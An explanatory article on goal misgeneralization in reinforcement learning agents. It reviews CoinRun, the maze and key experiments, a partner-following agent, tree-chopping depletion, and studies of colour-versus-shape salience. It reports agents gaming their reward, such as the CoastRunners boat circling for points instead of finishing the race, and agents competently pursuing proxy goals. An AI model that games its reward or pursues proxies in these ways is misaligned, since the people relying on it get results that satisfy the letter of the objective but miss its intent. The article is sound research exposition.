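# Goal formation in agents trained by reinforcement learning from scratch or from experience

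## Reward, value and goal in an agent that starts from nothing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, set by a rule called the reward function, which the designer writes. Most modern agents act through a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Some start with random weights and never train on human text. The best-known examples are the chess, Go and Atari programs from the AI laboratory DeepMind.

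Goal formation is the process by which training leads such an agent to pursue one thing rather than another. What it pursues can differ from what the designer rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the end of the level instead.

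### The learning loop

The example is a small simulated robot in a maze of square cells, one of which holds a charger. The reward function returns 1 when the robot enters that cell, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step.

On each step the robot receives an observation, here a picture of the maze from above. Its policy, the learned mapping from observations to actions, gives a probability to each of the four possible moves, and the robot makes one of them. The maze program then returns a reward and a new observation. At intervals a learning algorithm uses the recorded observations, actions and rewards to adjust the weights, so that moves which led to more reward become more probable. Early on the robot wanders at random and finds the charger by luck, but after many episodes it walks straight there.

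"More reward" means more in the long run. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and the discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the expected return is 1 for a robot one step from the charger, 0.81 for one three steps away, and about 0.39 for one ten steps away. Shorter routes therefore have higher returns, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

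Those three figures are values. The value function gives, for each situation, the return to expect from there if the agent keeps to its present policy. The robot does not start with this function and has to learn an estimate of it, V. One common rule changes the estimate after every step from a cell s to a cell s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which uses the reward r just received. α sets the fraction of the gap that each update closes. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the value of the cell beside the charger rises to 0.5 the first time the robot steps onto the charger. On the next run, the value of the cell one further back rises to 0.225, because the cell in front of it now has a value above 0. The estimates spread backwards from the charger towards the start, so the robot can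 distinguish good moves from bad ones even when it is far from any reward. Many agents have a separate output or network, called the critic, that produces this estimate, and they use it to evaluate the moves of the policy, called the actor.

A world model and search are optional additions to the agent. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action, often including the reward. Search means trying out sequences of actions in a simulator or a world model before acting. A robot with both could run "left, left, up" through its model, compare the result with those of other sequences, and make only the first move of the best one. If an imagined sequence ends before the robot reaches the charger, the value function estimates the reward still to come.

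### Three things that go by the name of goal

Textbooks call the reward signal the agent's goal. This is harmless when the question is how to solve a fixed task, but the difference between the reward signal and the agent's goal matters once a trained robot enters a maze it has never seen.

The reward function is code written by the designer that sits outside the network and ordinarily affects the policy only through updates during training. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, an engineer could delete it and the robot would still walk the same routes. The value function is the agent's learned summary of past rewards, and it can be badly wrong about cells the robot rarely entered. From here on, "goal" means what the trained agent competently steers towards across situations, including ones absent from training. This definition describes behaviour, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022)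 point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their own definition requires neither an inner representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

Suppose the charger stood in the same corner of every training maze. The reward function gives reward for reaching the charger, but the critic may learn to give the corner a high value whether or not a charger is there, and the policy may head for the corner too. Reaching the corner is then a proxy goal, which earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended goal. The policy and the critic may also learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues found a trained agent whose critic gave the highest value to one place, but whose policy moved the agent straight past it.

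Training cannot correct this, because every quantity in the update rule comes from a situation that the agent visited. A policy that goes to the charger and a policy that goes to the corner make the same moves and collect the same rewards in every training maze, so no update favours one over the other. Shah and colleagues state that, in learning systems generally, two settings of the weights can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which of them training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a given network and algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others.

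A single training situation that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy may not be enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where an apple earned +1 and a collision with a monster earned −1. Shields earned nothing, but a shielded agent that met a monster destroyed it and lost the shield. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields was useful. It ate some apples and was never rewarded for a shield, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two apart. In 200-step test episodes, where trained agents often wiped out the monsters early, it still kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour fell somewhere between what was intended and collecting shields unconditionally. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches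 without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

The short episodes had too few distinguishing levels, which are training situations where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended one. If a situation looks different but the wrong policy loses no reward in it, training on it does not shift the weights away from that policy.

### Misgeneralization, incompetence and a faulty reward

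Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward function stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues found a clear case in an agent that another team had built. The agent moved through a three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It received a positive reward for visiting the right next sphere and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere. During training, a partner bot walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. The experimenters then replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this one too, getting past every obstacle but accumulating negative rewards, even though its observations included its past rewards, which were evidence of the mistake.

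The same agent also showed a capability failure, in which an agent stops acting competently. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure lost less reward than skilfully pursuing the wrong partner, which drove the total far below zero. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

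Researchers can tell the two failures apart by eye in the sphere and bot examples, but a general test must be more exact. Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent pursues a goal and one in which it follows a mechanical rule with no goal. They calculate how probable the path is under each explanation, averaging over a list of possible goals for the first and over mechanical rules for the second. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are more probable under the first explanation. They checked this in a small grid world in which any open cell could be the goal. A path that led reliably to the target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.067.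 The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, as they acknowledge, and it requires a sensible list of possible goals, so researchers still judge most cases by watching the agent.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be able to do the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little extra tuning would make it do so. The two definitions can therefore classify the same agent differently. If a robot goes to the empty corner because its network cannot recognize a charger anywhere else, it misgeneralizes its goal under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but under the stricter one it may only lack a capability.

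Specification gaming has a different origin. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The standard example, which OpenAI describes first-hand in *faulty reward functions*, comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, but the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets and collecting a high score without completing the course.

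The boat scored well on a wrong reward function, whereas the sphere-visiting agent that followed the wrong bot scored badly on a correct one. These two kinds of failure can look identical from outside. If a designer carelessly specified a reward of 1 for reaching the corner, the robot would walk the same path as one that had learned the corner as a proxy for the charger. The remedies differ, because a better reward function would have kept the boat on the course, but the sphere-visiting agent already had a correct one.

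### What "from scratch" excludes

A from-scratch agent starts with random network weights and learns by reinforcement, with no prior training on human text. It therefore lacks a human-text prior, which is the set of concepts, habits and knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining. If such an agent learns to distinguish chargers from corners, it does so because the distinction helped it predict or obtain reward in its environment.

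An agent that "starts from nothing" still receives some things from its designers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) calls its program, AlphaZero, a *tabula rasa* (blank slate) learner. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, without human games to imitate or the handcrafted rules for judging positions that earlier chess programs relied on. But its designers gave it the rules of the game, a board encoding, a type of network, a search procedure, and a score of −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, a draw or a win.

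Learning from experience is a looser notion than learning from scratch. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes agents that learn predominantly from data they generate by acting, though human data may still play a part. One of its examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, learned mostly from experience but did not start from scratch. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then produced a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

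The designs can be ordered by generality, with AlphaZero at the narrow end. One algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but it needed a separately trained network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Its successor MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), learned a world model instead of being given the rules, and the same method covered 57 Atari video games as well as the three board games. Silver and Sutton propose much more general agents, which would learn over a whole lifetime from grounded rewards, meaning rewards computed from measured events in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Designs modelled on the brain, with a learned value function that judges plans, aim for similar generality.

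No working system trained from scratch has general competence yet. Silver and Sutton write that agents of the AlphaZero type "did not leap the gap" from closed simulations to open-ended reality, and they attribute the generality of language models to training on human data. News reports from 2026 are consistent with this. In February, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* contrasted trial-and-error learning with the internet text behind most of today's language models. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) still described superintelligence built with game-playing methods as something Silver's company wants to build. Any claim about the goals of a general from-scratch agent is therefore a prediction, drawn from systems that are either much narrower or built on human text.

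Researchers already apply lessons about learned goals from one kind of system to another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, opens with the agent that ran right instead of seeking its coin. But there is reason to expect that architecture matters, since some changes to it could make goal misgeneralization worse and others could reduce it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a biased model of the reward. Improving the agent's predictions of what follows from an action could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong thing. In the maze, a robot with a better map would reach the empty corner sooner. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization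 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that plan by way of intermediate targets, argues that adding an estimator to evaluate each proposed target can help, because it can reject the bad ones. The argument is strongest for targets that the agent cannot reach. The robot can reach the empty corner, and whether the estimator would reject that target depends on what it learned in mazes where the corner always held the charger.

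## How the CoinRun and maze agents learned the wrong goal

Experiments on goal misgeneralization began with a project at AI Safety Camp. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) presented four trained agents that kept their skills in new levels but pursued the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019 that a trained network might pursue an objective other than its training objective, and Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had each described a small environment for testing this. Koch and Langosco's team called the problem a lack of "objective robustness". Rohin Shah, who advised the team, suggested the name "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues used in the title of the expanded version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022.

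All four experiments adapt games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level. Because the levels differ so much, an agent has to learn skills that carry over to new levels instead of memorizing a few routes.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a side-view platform game. The character starts at the left end of the level and a coin lies at the right end, with lava, saws and moving monsters in between. The level ends if the character touches a hazard or after 1,000 steps. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin.

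The agent saw one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier frames. A convolutional network, which suits images, processed the frame and passed the result to two smaller networks, the actor and the critic. Training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method that limits how far each update can shift the policy. It ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The discount rate was 0.999, so a coin reached on the hundredth step still counted for about 91% of its full reward.

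In every training level, the coin lay at the right end. For the test, the team generated new levels and put the coin at a random place within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the different effect of changing the image's contrast as their example of a capability failure.

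Koch and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level, and separately how often it missed the coin and reached the end. They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time. They report the rates in a chart, without figures in the text. Agents trained with 2% random placement missed the coin and reached the end roughly a third as often as agents trained without random placement. They died or got stuck more often, perhaps because they had learned that running right was not always enough but were not yet good at reaching coins elsewhere. In a training run of this length, 2% is something like four million steps.

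Shah and colleagues reproduced the basic result with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory and almost 100 million training levels. They averaged over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. Agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level typically ignored it when it lay in the middle. When the experimenters made the coin invisible, the agents earned almost the same reward as before, so the coins they did collect were ones they happened to hit on the way to the end. This control is much better evidence than the videos of the agent, which Shah and colleagues describe as cherry-picked. Agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

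In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, another group retrained the original agent. Their agent beat its baseline by 3.63%, and they thought it plausible that the whole margin came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Koch's team also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. That agent also ran past the coin unless it bumped into it.

### Cheese, gems and keys

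The first maze experiment replaced the coin with a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner of a randomly generated maze. When the team placed it at random, the agent ignored it and still went to the upper right corner.

In both games the agent had learned to pursue a direction or a place and ignored a plainly visible object. The team suspected this was because "keep going right" is a simple rule to act on, so they designed a second maze where position was no help because the reward, a yellow gem, was at a random location. At test time the maze held a yellow star and a red gem. The agent went to the star almost every time, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. It had generalized by colour rather than shape. Later researchers have studied why agents learn one feature rather than another.

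In the fourth environment, the proxy is a means to the reward. The agent walks through a maze of keys and locked chests, picks up any key it touches, and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving chests unopened. Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A rule such as "all the keys first, then the chests" would also fit much of this behaviour and would be a milder mistake, because at the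 discount rate they used, delaying a chest by 20 steps lowers its value by only about 2%. But that rule makes it harder to explain the episodes in which the agent chased the displayed keys and lost the full reward for the chests it left unopened.

They compare this agent with humans, whose taste for high-calorie food helped them reproduce when food was scarce but now often leads to obesity. In their account, a failure of this kind requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, a proxy that tracks the reward during training, and a later situation in which the proxy no longer tracks it. They expect most realistic tasks to meet the first two conditions. Meeting all three does not guarantee a failure. They acknowledge that their experiments prove only that such failures exist, not that the failures will occur in tasks people care about.

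### What the critic valued

In PPO, the critic's estimates affect the updates during training, but only the actor chooses the moves. In principle, the two can therefore reflect different goals. If the critic had learned to value the coin, part of the agent would represent the correct goal even though the policy did not pursue it.

The evidence from CoinRun suggests the opposite. Koch and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter the critic's estimate. In both training and test levels, the wall at the end had a large influence, while the coin, enemies and saws only occasionally did. The method is crude because the direction of the influence was often hard to interpret. A saw could appear to raise the estimate, for example, so the team relied only on the size of the influence. They concluded that the wall appeared to influence the critic's estimate more than the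 coin did, though the coin might still have had some influence. They also tracked the estimate throughout one test episode. It rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than it did whenever the coin came into view.

An agent that chose its moves by comparing this critic's estimates would probably not have pursued the coin either. One episode and a set of pixel maps are weak evidence for that prediction. Later studies of network internals have examined related agents in more detail.

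### Following a partner and felling trees

The sphere-visiting agent that followed a wrong partner is a different kind of evidence, because its builders were not trying to produce a failure. They were studying "cultural transmission", in which an agent learns by watching others. The agent started each training episode without information about the correct order of the spheres. It could find the order by trial and error, receiving negative rewards for mistakes, or follow the partner bot, which always visited the spheres in the correct order. The bot disappeared at random, so the agent also learned to remember the order and finish alone.

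The reward function did not reward following itself. However, Shah and colleagues mention that training included an auxiliary loss, an extra error term that pushed the network to predict where the partner was. This loss helped the network track the partner, though not decide to follow it, so the case is not a pure example of what reward alone produces. Following was never a mistake during training, so the agent had no chance to learn to abandon a partner when following it led to penalties. In the test, the wrong partner never dropped out, so the agent was never left to finish alone. The agent's builders proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to follow selectively.

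In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, the agent learns continuously in a world that never resets, with no separate test phase. It earns reward by chopping down trees, and new trees appear faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to leave enough trees to keep regrowth quick. At first the agent acts at random and rarely chops anything, so about ten trees are usually standing and any improvement in chopping brings more reward. By the time it is good at chopping, it also chops when only one to three trees are left. The experimenters ran 256 copies of the world in parallel, and in most of them the trees disappeared.

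The agent then received almost no reward for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In versions where nothing could regrow on bare ground, it still cut down the last tree and could not recover.

The reward function was correct and active throughout. The agent's growing skill put it in an unfamiliar situation, and it corrected its behavior only after doing the damage. The label "goal misgeneralization" may not fit this case, because under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition a little extra tuning should have been enough to correct the behavior, and this agent took a long time to learn restraint. They also note that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the collection gives little indication of how often such failures happen in practice.

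### A calculation that separates goals from reflexes

The 2021 preprint defined a goal informally, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues compared the explanation that a system pursues a goal with the explanation that it follows rules. They based this comparison on a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues, which calls the first kind of system an "agent" and the second a "device".

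Write τ (tau) for the path that an observer has recorded. An agent with goal g makes the best move towards g with probability 1 − ε and a random move with probability ε. Since nobody knows its goal or its error rate ε, the calculation averages over both:

p_agent(τ) = (1/N) Σ_g ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | g) dε

N is the number of goals on the list. In the grid world used for the check, the list contained every cell the agent could reach, plus the intended goal. A device is a table that assigns one move to each thing that may lie directly ahead (an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal). Averaging over all such tables and over ε gives p_device(τ). If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from a goal-directed policy is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

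For example, suppose an agent moves ten steps to the right in a straight line across an open 20-by-20 grid. With four possible moves, a quarter of all tables assign "right" to an empty cell, and each of them predicts this path. The goals that predict it well are the cells at or beyond its end in the same row, which are at most 10 of the 400. Goals in other rows add little because they allow many equally short routes. The device explanation is therefore about ten times more probable. Now suppose the path bends around several walls and ends at the same cell from many different starting points. A table that registers only "wall ahead" cannot produce a left turn at one wall and a right turn at the next except by chance, so the goal explanation is more probable.

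The method can thus distinguish a route-finder from a simple reflex, but its answer depends on which goals and devices are listed. A rule such as "run right, and jump when something is in the way" is too complicated for the four-entry tables. If a version for CoinRun included it, the CoinRun agent might well be classified as a device. The check also used artificial paths. According to an appendix to the later version of their preprint, Koch and colleagues generated paths to imitate their maze agents, a successful agent, and an agent that wanders at random until it stumbles on a memorized route. The high score for the misgeneralizing path shows that the calculation works on a clear case, but it does not establish what the trained CoinRun agent was doing.

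### Was "move right" a goal?

One could object that the CoinRun agent had no goal, only a habit. Koch's team describe what it learned in two ways, as reaching the far right end of the level and as the rule "move right". Because every level runs from left to right, an agent fitting either description would behave in almost the same way. A network without memory could succeed in every training level by pressing right and jumping over obstacles. The invisible-coin control rules out any strong attraction to the coin, but it does not show whether the agent had a habit or a goal.

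The maze results are harder to explain as a habit of moving in a fixed direction. The mazes are generated with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so the way to the upper right corner often leads left or down first. An agent that only pressed up and right would soon be stuck in a dead end, so the agent had to find the route from the picture. In the gem experiment, the yellow star appeared at random locations, so no fixed direction would have led to it. Each agent steered towards the same kind of endpoint across many layouts, which is what "goal" means when it describes behaviour. The mechanism underneath may still be crude. The agent that tried to pick up the keys in its inventory display was responding to the image of a key in a place where no key could be collected.

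Another objection is that these agents had goals, but the goals weren't wrong. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which introduced CoinRun, describes the aim of each level as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Because the coin was always there, the agent had no reason to treat the coin, rather than the end of the level, as the goal.

Shah and colleagues show how easily this happens with an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from two of a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by weighting cost, number of stops and night travel. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, which means she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2, the weights of someone who enjoys expensive night flights. Both sets of weights fit the examples equally well, because the non-stop flight she chose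 each time scores highest under either set. Given a new list, the assistant books the flight the customer would like least.

Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin as the goal, but they argue that this ambiguity is exactly the problem, since realistic tasks are full of features that occur together in training and separately later. The argument is convincing for CoinRun. The reward function gives a reward for touching the coin wherever it is, so the intended goal was well defined in the test levels even though the agent could not have identified it from the training levels. The argument is weaker for the gem maze. A reward for yellow gems does not determine whether a yellow star or a red gem is the better substitute, so that experiment shows how the agent resolved an ambiguity, but not that it resolved it wrongly.

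The CoinRun agent's high training reward did not show that the coin controlled its behaviour, whether the agent had a habit or a goal. The difference would matter in a level that ran from right to left. An agent with a habit of moving right would press against the wall where it started, while an agent that sought the end of the level would turn around. Koch and colleagues consider misdirected goals more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. But a skilful habit can also lead to bad outcomes, as with the sphere-visiting agent, which did far worse than random movement with a strategy that could just as well be called a habit of following.

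## What decides which feature becomes the goal

The agent in the colour-and-shape maze followed colour rather than shape. In the 2022 version, where the training object was a yellow line, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The reward function did not determine this choice, so the explanation must lie in the network, the pictures, the training history or chance.

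Langosco and colleagues expected that when an agent learns a proxy instead of the intended goal, the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often.

### Features that are easy before training starts

The salience of a feature is how readily training makes a network rely on it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify images of objects that came in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, where two of these features predicted the correct label equally well. A linear readout of the networks' internal activity recovered colour more accurately than shape when those two were paired, and shape more accurately than texture.

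The same ranking held in networks with random weights, before any training. Training sometimes made the losing feature harder to recover than it had been at the start, although that feature predicted the answer perfectly. A from-scratch agent also starts with random weights, so its first updates probably build on whatever features those weights make available. This is an analogy, though, because the classifiers learn from labelled pictures rather than from reward.

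A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a difficult one that predicts the right answer better. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried a feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half carried one that needed several layers. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the right answer only 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. The 2023 paper *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* calls this ease of extraction "availability" and likewise concludes, from theory and experiments, that it can outweigh how well a feature predicts the answer. If agents learn in the same way, a proxy could become the goal even when pursuing it fails to earn reward in some training levels.

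### The same training with a different random seed

Colour is often the easy feature. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), every architecture tested on simple drawn shapes relied on colour far more than on any other cue. This reliance could explain the yellow gem, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 maze agents and arrived at a narrower explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

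They first noticed a flaw in the original maze. Shrinking the picture to the size the agent received made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the flaw alone did not explain the original result.

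They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference and navigated just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents went to the line and others to the gem.

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents that learned to use the green channel went to the green line, while those that used the red channel, where a green line does not appear, went to the gem. But the yellow gem also shows up in the green channel, so something else must also have drawn the green-channel agents to the line. Against a black background,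 an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experimenter who had trained ten agents would probably have missed it. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found the choice of goal hard to explain. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the researchers tried to trace the choice to subtle features of the environment.

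### Agents with two training goals in a row

The agents described so far each had one training goal. An experiment published in May 2026 tested what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another. It used mazes on 8-by-8 grids, where each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. In the basic version, the agent had to reach the only object in the maze, which was a cross, plus, diamond or ring colored black, red or blue.

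The experimenters trained each agent, a convolutional network with 4.8 million randomly initialised weights, using PPO for 3 million steps per stage. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and another 96 went on to a second stage with a red or black goal. The first analysis covered these 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object in the maze that was not the goal, bringing the total to 298.

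For the tests, the experimenters added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the experimenters recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. The training reward did not determine what an agent should do with two objects it had never been trained to reach.

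Most of the agents' choices fitted a ranking of the objects. The experimenters gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. A larger gap between two scores means a more lopsided result. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, not counting near-ties. The scores could not have been this accurate if agents had often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They describe behaviour and do not show that the network stores a ranking.

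On average, shape influenced these choices more than colour did. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, mainly pursued crosses. In some cases colour mattered more, and an agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

This reverses the ranking that Hermann and Lampinen found and that Langosco and colleagues saw in their maze. The experimenters attribute the strength of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, but the studies in which colour won also used them. The pictures differed between studies in resolution, background, and the shapes and colours shown. Salience therefore seems to depend on the combination of network and pictures, and neither colour nor shape always wins.

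Training history had several effects:

- **Persistence.** Agents still valued the features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not have them.
- **Strengthening.** A feature that both goals shared ended up with a higher value than if it had appeared only in the second.
- **Inhibition.** When the goals shared one feature, the agent valued the new feature of the second goal much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that already valued red learned little about the shape of its next red goal.
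- **Order.** Swapping the two stages could change the final preferences substantially, but only when the goals shared a feature.

Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

### Latent policy gradients

The experimenters wanted to predict these preferences from the training sequence alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

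Each object has a list φ (phi) with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it does not. The ten latent weights, w, stand for what the agent has learned to value. A saliency matrix, S, sets how easily each feature gains value, and its off-diagonal entries let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. The value of an object is

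v = φ · Sw

Here an object's "value", v, means how strongly it attracts the agent, not the critic's estimate of return. If the maze holds one object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). If it holds two objects with values v₁ and v₂, the predicted chances of reaching the first, the second, and neither are in the ratio exp(v₁) : exp(v₂) : 1.

Simulated training adjusts w to increase

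J = p + τh(p)

where p is the chance of reaching the training goal and h(p) is its entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is highest when p is one half. The number τ (tau) sets how much entropy counts. Without that term the goal's value would keep growing, because a higher value always makes success a little more likely. The slope of J with respect to the weights is

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

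Sᵀφ is a fixed direction that depends only on the goal's features and their salience, so training moves the weights along that line. The factor (1 − τv) reaches zero when v = 1/τ, and the movement stops there. All the settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a plane (a hyperplane, since w has ten dimensions). Training to convergence takes w to the nearest point on that plane, which is called a projection:

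w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The term 1/τ − v is the gap between the goal's current value and its required value, and the formula divides this gap among the goal's features according to their salience. A second stage starts from the first stage's final weights and projects them onto the plane for the second goal.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that salience is 1 for every colour and 2 for every shape, that no feature affects another, that 1/τ is 5, and that all the weights start at zero. The agent first trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, so its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The gap is also 5, so the weights become 1 for red and 2 for cross. Multiplying by salience again gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4. A feature that is twice as salient gains four times the value because salience affects both how far the weight moves and how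 much the weight affects behaviour.

A maze contains a blue cross worth 4 and a red diamond worth 1. When the agent reaches one of them, it reaches the cross about 95% of the time.

The agent then trains on a red diamond, which already has a value of 1 because it is red. That leaves a gap of 4. The red feature gets 0.8 of that and the diamond feature gets 3.2.

| Values in the illustration | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
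|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| After further training on the red diamond | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The agent still prefers the red cross, its old goal, to the red diamond it has just trained on, and would choose the red cross about 69% of the time. Cross kept its value because nothing in the second stage changed it, and red gained value. Diamond reached only 3.2, instead of the 4 it would have reached if the agent had trained on the red diamond alone, because red already accounted for part of the reward.

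Reversing the stages would reverse the preference. If the first goal had been a blue cross, the two goals would have shared no feature, and both would have ended with a value of 5, whichever came first. This is consistent with the finding that order matters only when the goals share a feature.

Fitting the model to the real agents gave values of 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 each for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black, on a scale where the illustration would have 1 for colours and 4 for shapes. The diamond was weaker than red, as the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond had suggested. With the fitted τ of 0.698 (1/τ of about 1.4), the model predicts that a fully trained agent reaches its own goal about 81% of the time, compared with over 99% in the illustration. Training on one feature also affected others. For example, training on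 a diamond tended to make circles more attractive, and training on a cross made rings less attractive.

### How rival models compare

The model has 57 adjustable numbers (55 in S, plus τ and a starting value for the weights), which all 298 agents share. The experimenters compared it with simpler and more complicated versions, measuring the error of each by its KL divergence from the agents' actual choices (0 for a perfect prediction).

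| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, but no effect of one feature on another | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
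| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

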